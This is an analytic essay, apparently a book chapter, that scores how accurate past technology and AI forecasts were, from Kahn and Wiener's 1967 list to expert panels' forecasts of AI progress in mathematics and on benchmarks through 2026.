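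The economists wrongly assumed that a limit that had held throughout history would always hold. People who dismiss every forecast of a break make the same mistake, and they would have been wrong at some point about 12 of AI Impacts' 38 trends. But someone who predicted a large break in each of those trends every decade would have been wrong almost every time. A forecaster who starts from a 1% chance of a large break per decade needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds. An aircraft whose range will soon span the Atlantic could provide evidence that strong, unlike a general sense that the times are changing.

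## Long-range technology forecasts scored decades later

Counts of past breaks help estimate how often trends jump, but they don't measure how well people at the time foresaw technological change. Several researchers have tested that by checking every item in long lists of old predictions, which avoids the selection effect in collections of famous mistakes. The results still vary enormously, and much of the variation comes from how each researcher defined success.

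### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) reported in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that a panel judged fewer than half of them to have come true on time.

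Muehlhauser (2017), in a study of long-range forecasting for a grant-making organisation, describes how the forecasts were scored. Eight people with scientific and industrial experience independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale. Forecasts that had come true received a 1 if they were truly remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant "not yet", and a 4 or 5 meant a mistake. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met this standard.

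Under this rule, one panellist's score could make a sound but unremarkable forecast fail. Such a forecast earns 2s, so if seven panellists gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, its average was 2.125 and it failed. The share of innovations that most panellists thought had arrived may therefore be higher than 45%.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts concerned human hibernation, and another predicted that engineers would use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967,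 so forecasters could extend the trend.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading, in which they only meant that most of the items had a good chance. But they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That covers probabilities from about 17% to 83%, so they must have put the first hundred above 83%. If they gave each a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was:

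0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Someone who said 50% every time would have had a better Brier score, 0.25. But a poor score does not show that the list was useless. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation was, so we can't tell whether getting 45 right was easy or hard.

### Military technology for 2020

The most favourable result comes from military forecasts. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s, nearly all for 2020. The five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the predictions, with at least four grading each one.

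Graders counted a prediction as right if, in any technologically developed country, the predicted system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit, and the prediction of a warplane with tilting rotors mostly got half credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

As in Albright's study, information technology did best. The 38 predictions about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large was unlikely to be due to chance, but they treated the predictions as independent, and many overlap. One was that munitions would find a tank by themselves, another that loitering munitions would do so, and a third that swarms of armed drones would destroy ground targets. Progress in guidance could make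 all three come true together.

The list also contained nearly opposite forecasts, so some would be correct whatever happened. One forecaster said laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected a laser on a combat aircraft to destroy enemy aircraft.

Kott and Perconti's still higher figure, 89%, is the share of predictions that pointed to an area where research had advanced and was continuing. By that standard, a forecast of a working weapon can count as correct even if nobody has built one. The figure may help someone who manages a research budget, but it is a poor measure of how well forecasters predicted what would exist in 2020.

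### Forecasts with a date attached

Other researchers required the date to be roughly right. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) called a forecast successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. Of the nine features of a forecast they tested, only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful by this standard, but only 14% of longer ones were.

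Kott and Perconti describe their own score of 0.76 as far higher than this 14%, but the two scores measure different things. Under the timing rule, a prediction made in 1995 that a technology would arrive in 2020 has a 25-year horizon, so it counts as correct only if the technology arrives within seven and a half years of 2020.

| Year the technology arrives | Ready by 2020? | Within 30% of the horizon? |
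|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Success | Failure |
| 2015 | Success | Success |
| 2026 | Failure | Success |
| Never | Failure | Failure |

A forecaster who predicts developments that are about to happen, and allows 25 years for them, will score very well under the first rule and badly under the second.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the timing rule to a wider collection. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. From 16 of them, Mullins's team extracted 761 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and were specific enough to check. The team could determine the outcomes of 435, of which 152 (35%) were successful. The successes included 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37%), 10 of 32 energy forecasts (31%) and 17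 of 91 economic forecasts (19%).

Mullins also rescored *The Year 2000*, using the forecasts the team could verify, and counted 12 of 32 (about 38%) as correct. That is not far below Albright's 45%, though the two assessments used different forecasts and scoring rules.

Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that longer-range forecasts were no less successful. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, and those for more than twenty years ahead 36%. But the permitted error grows with the horizon, from a six-year window for a ten-year forecast to an eighteen-year window for a thirty-year one. Similar success rates therefore don't mean that people could date distant events as precisely as near ones.

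Forecasts that came from asking experts succeeded 17% of the time, while Mullins estimated that an uninformed guess would succeed 21% of the time. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing. The expert forecasts were not, but this does not show that they were better, so the data do not support the claim in the study's summary that every method beat guessing. Extending trends in numerical data did clearly beat guessing, with a 49% success rate.

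### The dispute over futurists

People disagree more sharply about those who make a career of bold predictions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether futurists' poor reputation was a good reason to ignore long-range arguments about AI. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of science fiction. Their fame as novelists depended little on whether their predictions came true, so choosing them avoided selecting people for successful predictions.

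Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead, leaving ambiguous cases and near misses out of the percentages. The last column of this table counts them as wrong.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's figure | Counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
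| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in the works. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record looked really bad, but concluded that the three writers' combined record was mediocre and far from hopeless. He admits having no numerical standard for "fine". He also had a stake in the answer, since he was arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously.

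The other side of the dispute relies heavily on Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who argues that information technology improves exponentially. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Estimates of the share that came true vary widely between assessors.

| Grader | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
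| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| A strict critic | 59 for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

The first count appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, and the second in Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Both counts include predictions that Kurzweil called "essentially correct". The volunteers worked for Stuart Armstrong, whose study of AI dates came up earlier. His *Assessing Kurzweil* adds "true" and "weakly true" answers together. The critic used an encyclopaedia's summary of Kurzweil's predictions, counted only those that were true as written, and found 4 of 59 correct. None of the other well-known futurists the critic could score got more than 10% right.

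### How one prediction gets opposite grades

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in a wide range of sizes and shapes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this as true, writing that people carried smartphones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins, and that hearing aids contained computers. He added that "personal computer" should cover any computer that serves one person.

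The strict critic marked a similar prediction false. In the encyclopaedia's version, people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. The critic accepted only the book-sized ones, and because the sentence joined the four sizes with "and", all four had to be right.

Part of the gap comes from wording. Kurzweil's sentence mentions a range of sizes and the summary lists four particular ones, so the two graders judged slightly different claims. How generously they read those claims matters more. A phone in a pocket is "embedded in clothing" only on a very loose reading, while a grader who demands all four sizes gives no credit for a forecast that was plainly heading in the right direction.

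The second half of Kurzweil's sentence was also harder to predict than the first. Computers had been shrinking for decades, so a wider range of sizes was easy to predict in 1999, but predicting that computers would be common as jewellery was bold. If only the first half came true, a grader could record one success, one failure, or one of each, and the sentence would count as 100%, 0% or 50% correct in Kurzweil's average.

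One of Armstrong's volunteers noticed the same problem with a prediction about roads. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be used for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks for adding that local roads would mostly stay the same.

If both sides used the same rules, the gap would narrow but probably not close. Counting every near miss as wrong gives Clarke 40%, still far above 7%. The strict critic accepted that the three novelists had done much better than the futurists, but objected that Arb had credited them with statements that weren't predictions, such as a series of questions about whether computers might spoil people's interest in sport. Kurzweil's longer-range predictions were less accurate. Karnofsky notes that volunteers who later graded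 the predictions for 2019 judged 52% of them outright false, and that false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

Karnofsky is right that a forecaster can be overconfident and still have ideas worth hearing. A 40% success rate would be impressive for predictions that informed people gave a 5% chance, but poor for predictions they gave a 90% chance. Arb's graders tried to allow for this by rating how far each prediction departed from the common view of its time. Of the predictions rated difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on these than on their other predictions. That would be strange if the difficulty ratings were accurate, although the numbers are small enough for chance to explain it.

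The graders knew what had happened, so hindsight bias could have affected those ratings and how the graders read vague sentences. For example, Asimov wrote in 1964 that people would use the screen of a telephone to study documents and read passages from books. A modern reader pictures a smartphone, but Asimov may have been thinking of a machine on a desk.

### Whether, when and with what effect

A single accuracy figure can combine three abilities: predicting whether something will happen, when it will happen, and what difference it will make. Albright's panel scored whether and when together, so an innovation that arrived in 2005 would have counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti deliberately didn't score what difference a technology made, reasoning that whether an army adopts a weapon depends on wars and politics, which a technology forecaster should not have to predict.

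The evidence conflicts on who best predicts whether an event will happen and when. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are better at predicting whether, since expert opinion produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, and that numerical methods are better at predicting when. In Mullins's data, experts did worst at both. Only 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts (67%) that extended numerical trends.

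Nearly all those expert forecasts came from a single RAND Corporation study published in 1964, so Mullins's result may reflect one panel's weaknesses. Some of the gap probably also comes from differences in how hard the questions were, because people use trend analysis for things that already have a trend, such as the size of cities, and turn to experts when there is no trend to extend.

Arb's data allow a rough test of the third ability. Arb's graders separated predictions about what a technology could do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives figures for all predictions and for the purely technological ones, so the figures for the others come from subtracting the second set from the first. The table leaves out ambiguous cases.

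| Author | Technology alone | Technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three men predicted machines better than they predicted what people would do with them. That fits Ridley's observation that the missing predictions are mostly about how technology is used. It also fits the low score for economic forecasts in Mullins's study, though most of those forecasts were about output and growth and had little to do with new technology.

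### The short run and the long run

Ridley repeated Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. *The Perils of Prediction* attributes the short-run overestimation to the press attention that a promising technology attracts.

The pattern would arise if people made linear forecasts of exponential growth. Suppose a technology has one million users after its launch and the number doubles every two years, while an enthusiast expects five million more every year. After four years, the forecast is about 20 million users, but the actual number is 4 million. After twelve years, the two figures are almost equal, at about 60 million. After twenty years, the forecast is about 100 million, but the actual number is about a billion. If growth levels off early, however, the linear forecast is always too high, and the second half of the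 saying is false.

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters were as likely to date an event too early as too late. Mullins also plotted the direction of the error against the length of the forecast and found no trend. If the saying held for dates, longer forecasts should have dated events too late more often. But the forecasts Mullins studied all looked at least ten years ahead, so they provide no evidence about the short run.

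A more serious problem with the even split is that Mullins could measure a timing error only for events that happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in the analysis never came true. If someone predicted a machine for 1985 and it still doesn't exist, that forecast drops out of the comparison, although it was the most premature of all. Some of the 187 concerned quantities such as growth rates, and these could have been too high or too low. But including the failed forecasts of new technologies would shift the balance towards people who expected too much too soon.

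The experts seem to have expected too many things to work, and to have expected the ones that did work to take too long. Of the 58 events they forecast, 39 never happened, and the other 19 happened about six years earlier than predicted on average. Counting only those 19 makes the experts look too cautious. The six-year figure may also be an exaggeration, because some of the things they predicted already existed. For example, they expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942.

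Other forecasting records don't fit the saying either. Kurzweil overpredicted change more at twenty years than at ten, the opposite of what the saying implies, though his twenty-year predictions, for 2019, were also bolder. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead, and more than half of the innovations they forecast failed to arrive in time. The saying is hard to refute because it doesn't define the short run or the long run, so a believer can always wait longer. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would follow one group's forecasts of the same measure at several horizons.

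### The cost of energy

Energy costs allow a cleaner test because researchers can compare forecasts with measured costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies with experts' forecasts and with forecasts they made using simple models.

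Some of the models assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, a generalised form of Moore's law. Others use Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

cost = starting cost × (total production)^(−b)

Here total production is measured as a multiple of the starting amount. If b is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 52%.

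The models' central forecasts were closer to the real costs than the experts' were. The experts were also overconfident, since their ranges contained the real costs much less often than the models' ranges did. Almost all forecasts of both kinds underestimated how far costs would fall. Meng and colleagues suspected that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data did not reflect.

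In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a drop of 23% and the fastest implies less than 46%, compared with an actual drop of about 80%.

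Forecasts of the world's solar capacity were just as far off. The Economist's *Sun Machines* (2024) reports that in 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. Greenpeace's forecast of 921 gigawatts had seemed wildly optimistic, but capacity had reached 1,419 gigawatts by 2023.

Many of these numbers came from scenarios that assumed governments would adopt no new policies, so they were not quite predictions of what would happen. But that assumption can't explain all of the error in costs, because solar panels had been getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades. Someone who extended that trend would have come much closer than modellers who expected it to slow down.

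Forecasters have sometimes been too optimistic about clean energy, as they were about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. People remember solar power, which forecasters underrated, because it surprised them.

### Evidence about sudden change

Most of the successes on these lists came from steady trends. Albright found the highest accuracy in information technology, as did Kott and Perconti, and Mullins found it among forecasts that extended trends. Even the forecasters who got solar power wrong did so because they didn't trust a trend. These results are good evidence that people can foresee gradual improvement decades ahead when they have a record to extend, but very little evidence about whether they can foresee discontinuities.

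Arb's group of difficult predictions comes closest to testing forecasts of sudden change. These predictions went beyond the trend of the time or had no trend to draw on. The three novelists together were right on 25 of their 62, or 40%. But the group also included predictions that were merely "oddly detailed", and a prediction can be surprising without involving a jump in a measured trend. Several of Kahn and Wiener's worst forecasts, such as human hibernation, would have needed a breakthrough that never happened.

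Scoring a list of predictions also ignores the changes that nobody predicted. Suppose forecasters name 100 new technologies and 76 appear, along with 200 others that none of them mentioned. Their accuracy is 76%, but they foresaw only 76 of the 276 technologies that appeared, or 28%. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study and note that a country can suffer just as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one it expected but that never appeared. For sudden and unprecedented change, the missed technologies may matter most.

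These lists include even fewer forecasts that something will not happen, the kind a sceptic would make. Kott and Perconti describe one exception, a set of 18 scenarios about mental health care from 1981. The forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to, and thirty years later 13 of the 18 forecasts had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence of skill, though few of the changes in this field were likely to be abrupt.

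Very few of the forecasts included a probability. Kahn and Wiener gave one rough figure for a hundred innovations, and the energy experts gave ranges. Arb recorded no probabilities, because Karnofsky was more interested in whether the predictions were surprising and right than in how confident the forecasters had been. Kott and Perconti removed qualifications from the forecasts they graded. If a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they changed it to say that the technology would be available by then. Some of these forecasters had discussed the uncertainty at length, so a grader who marks the shortened sentence wrong may be faulting them for confidence they never expressed.

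## Forecasts about AI tested by events up to 2026

Since 2020, many people forecasting AI have given probabilities or dates, so we can measure their errors more exactly than Kahn and Wiener's. AI also advanced so fast in these years that some results surprised nearly everyone who had made a public forecast. These forecasts therefore test foresight about abrupt change better than the older lists, where most of the successes came from steady trends.

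### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts answered questions about dangers to humanity and the technologies behind them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

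Four of the answers were about AI systems' results on tests of skill. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported it.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
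| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are probably not independent, because a better language model usually scores higher on all such tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on several later benchmarks also rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would show that the superforecasters gave the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500, a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour.

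At the opposite extreme, if any AI that could win an Olympiad gold medal could also achieve the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the medal, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. The true ratio is somewhere between 3.7 and 65. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but a single mistake about the pace of language models could explain all four misses.

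The same superforecasters overestimated progress in clean technology. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, and they expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI, so this error in the other direction is evidence against a general bias for or against change. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about clean technology.

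Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat either a rule that extends the current trend or one that predicts no change. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. A trend rule misses every discontinuity, so its good score here is little evidence of how to forecast one.

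The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but there was almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

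The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers to one question in the spring of 2026 with its answers from the previous summer. The question asks how AI's effect on society by 2040 will rank on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century) and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2040.

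AI progress has already outpaced some of the shorter-range forecasts. In late 2025 the panel was asked to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

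A reader pointed out that this score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck may have raised the score. The question asks only for the best score, so the forecast was still far too low, but skill probably improved less than the score did.

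Another forecast concerned the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was more than four-fifths of the growth expected over eight months, and METR reported it less than three weeks after the survey opened. The experts had partly misjudged what AI could already do, since Anthropic had built the model before the survey opened.

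### Corrections to the panel's results

The institute misworded the panel's best-known early finding. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Readers noticed that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality.

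These can differ considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it does not. The forecaster's expected share is:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%

The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and corrected its text. *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Nobody can recover the experts' actual probabilities from that number, and some experts may have misread the question in the same way.

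Another correction changed the starting figure for a forecast about work. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030. Participants saw a starting figure of 2%, but a later version of the study behind it gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The experts thought they were predicting a ninefold rise, but 18% is only a little over four times the corrected figure. They might have given a higher forecast if they had seen that figure.

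### The odds on a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), in August and September 2025 the panel's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

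The panel's middle estimate for 2030 was close to what a simple base rate implies. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, which gives about an 18% chance of at least one more within five years. A forecaster who thought AI had raised the rate should have given a higher estimate, and a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%.

The two sides also trusted different insiders. Those with low forecasts could cite the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of them and would do so within about a year and a half. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier-Stokes. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve it, but his date was off by about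 two months. He had a commercial motive to sound optimistic, but he also knew things about current research that most forecasters did not.

The scores may not reflect any of this because of an oddity in the rules. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general agreement among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he cut his forecast for 2027 to 2% after finding this rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Since nobody published a solution in 2025, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no. The experts who said 10% will then look slightly too optimistic, even though the event happened a year after they made their forecast.

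### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it was correct.

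Several people had put their expectations on record, and the table lists them in order.

| Date of record | Forecaster | Expected date of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | Matt Schwartz, in a $200 bet at even odds | By the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, a public forecasting site | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner | About 2050, in others' reports |
| Just before the proof | Metaculus | About 2035 |

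The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the Metaculus figures, warns that many of the site's users do not update their forecasts. He assumes that an up-to-date estimate would have been earlier than 2035 but still well after 2026. The shift from the 2040s to 2035 in about four months shows that at least some users were responding to that year's other mathematical results.

A median forecast of 2035 still leaves some chance of a proof in 2026. If the chance were the same every day, that median would imply about a 1% chance in the last six weeks of 2026. When someone asked Claude for the probability over a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. A low number was reasonable for such a short period, but nothing justified enough confidence to go twenty times lower than 1%. Zvi adds that the question was itself a clue, because someone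 might ask it after hearing that a proof existed.

Superforecasters answered a slightly different question. Understanding AI reports that they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem, which could be the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. One surprise at those odds is little evidence about their calibration.

Accounts of Tao's forecast differ on whether the problem could be solved before 2050. In a list that Zvi quotes, he says that it needed "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". According to a Wall Street Journal story, republished as the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he thought a solution could not be expected before 2050. A solution in 2026 is consistent with "by 2050" but not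 with "not before 2050", so these paraphrases don't support assigning him a probability.

Tao's reasons for his forecast are better documented than the date he gave. In a March interview he said that mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or a new link found between distant fields. He may turn out to be right about that, but James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much the proof relied on new concepts and how much on existing techniques. If it did need new mathematics, Tao was right about the difficulty but misjudged how fast AI could overcome it.

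Very few people predicted 2026. Schwartz won his bet against the mathematician Daniel Litt, but a single bet at even odds shows only that he was willing to risk $200. In July 2026, a user called Myk wrote that the hypothesis would be settled on 21 November, the day the checkers confirmed the proof. But Myk also wrote in the same post that AI would overturn Gödel's theorem the following February. The post reads as a comic story, and when many people invent timelines, one will sometimes match a date exactly.

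Not all forecasters had been pessimistic about Millennium problems in general. On an older Metaculus question, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028*, 182 people gave a combined estimate of 58%. Another Metaculus question, listed beside isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020), had 61 forecasters, whose median date for the next solution by anyone was September 2031. The two groups disagreed by years, so the Metaculus forecast depends on which question one picks.

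### What people said after the proof

After the proof came out, some commentators said it was not very surprising. The Hindustan Times wrote that it was not completely unexpected, because OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. Zvi wrote that he had felt only a small lurch and that his views had mostly not changed, because earlier advances had already changed them.

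Dated records contain little evidence that informed people foresaw the proof that autumn. Tao made his remark after the October announcement, and six weeks after that announcement the Metaculus median was still near 2035. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, called the weaker result a "colossal shock" and the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking.

Zvi's account is easier to defend because he had written something similar before the proof. In December 2024, Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine that an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis and to feel the shock then, since the news would come sooner or later. Zvi endorsed the exercise that week, and after the proof he admitted that its timing had surprised him. Both men had evidence that they had expected the event eventually, but neither had predicted it for 2026.

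All these remarks are anecdotes and do not measure hindsight bias. To measure it, researchers would need to compare the probabilities people gave in October with what the same people remembered in December, as in Fischhoff and Beyth's study of Nixon's trips. They would also have to allow for legitimate learning, because someone who read about quasi-Riemann in October had good reason to raise their estimate, so "I was less surprised than most" may be accurate. Journalists also choose which reactions to print, and people who felt foolish may have kept quiet.

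In the week after the Riemann proof, traders on prediction markets raised the probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. The odds rose from 1:19 to about 1:1, so traders treated the proof as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19. Zvi thought they had overreacted, although he thought 5% had been too low.

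### Cotra's model and its date

Some forecasters expected AI to improve rapidly and explained why, yet may still have set the date too late. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as Biological Anchors, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reviews how it has fared. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, averaging several guesses that included comparisons with the human brain. She then projected how fast developers' effective computation would grow:

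effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

The date at which this quantity reached the requirement was her forecast, and the median fell in the early 2050s.

Most of the premises have held up well. AI improved mainly because companies trained larger models with more computation, as many people in 2020 doubted it would. Cotra came close on the growth of spending and the price of computation. Her large error was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. The research group Epoch AI later put the figure at about 200%, a tripling.

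Differences in yearly growth rates compound. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 14, while tripling every year multiplies it by about 59,000. To see how this affects the predicted date of human-level AI, suppose that it needs a trillion times the effective computation of 2020. The figures below are illustrative, except for 3.6, which is Epoch's estimate of the recent yearly growth in computation itself.

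| Yearly growth in computation | Wait if algorithms improve 30% a year | Wait if they triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 18 years | 12 years |
| 1.5 times, if spending slows | 41 years | 18 years |

The error matters less when computation grows faster, so it matters most in the later decades of a long forecast, when companies can no longer multiply their spending every year.

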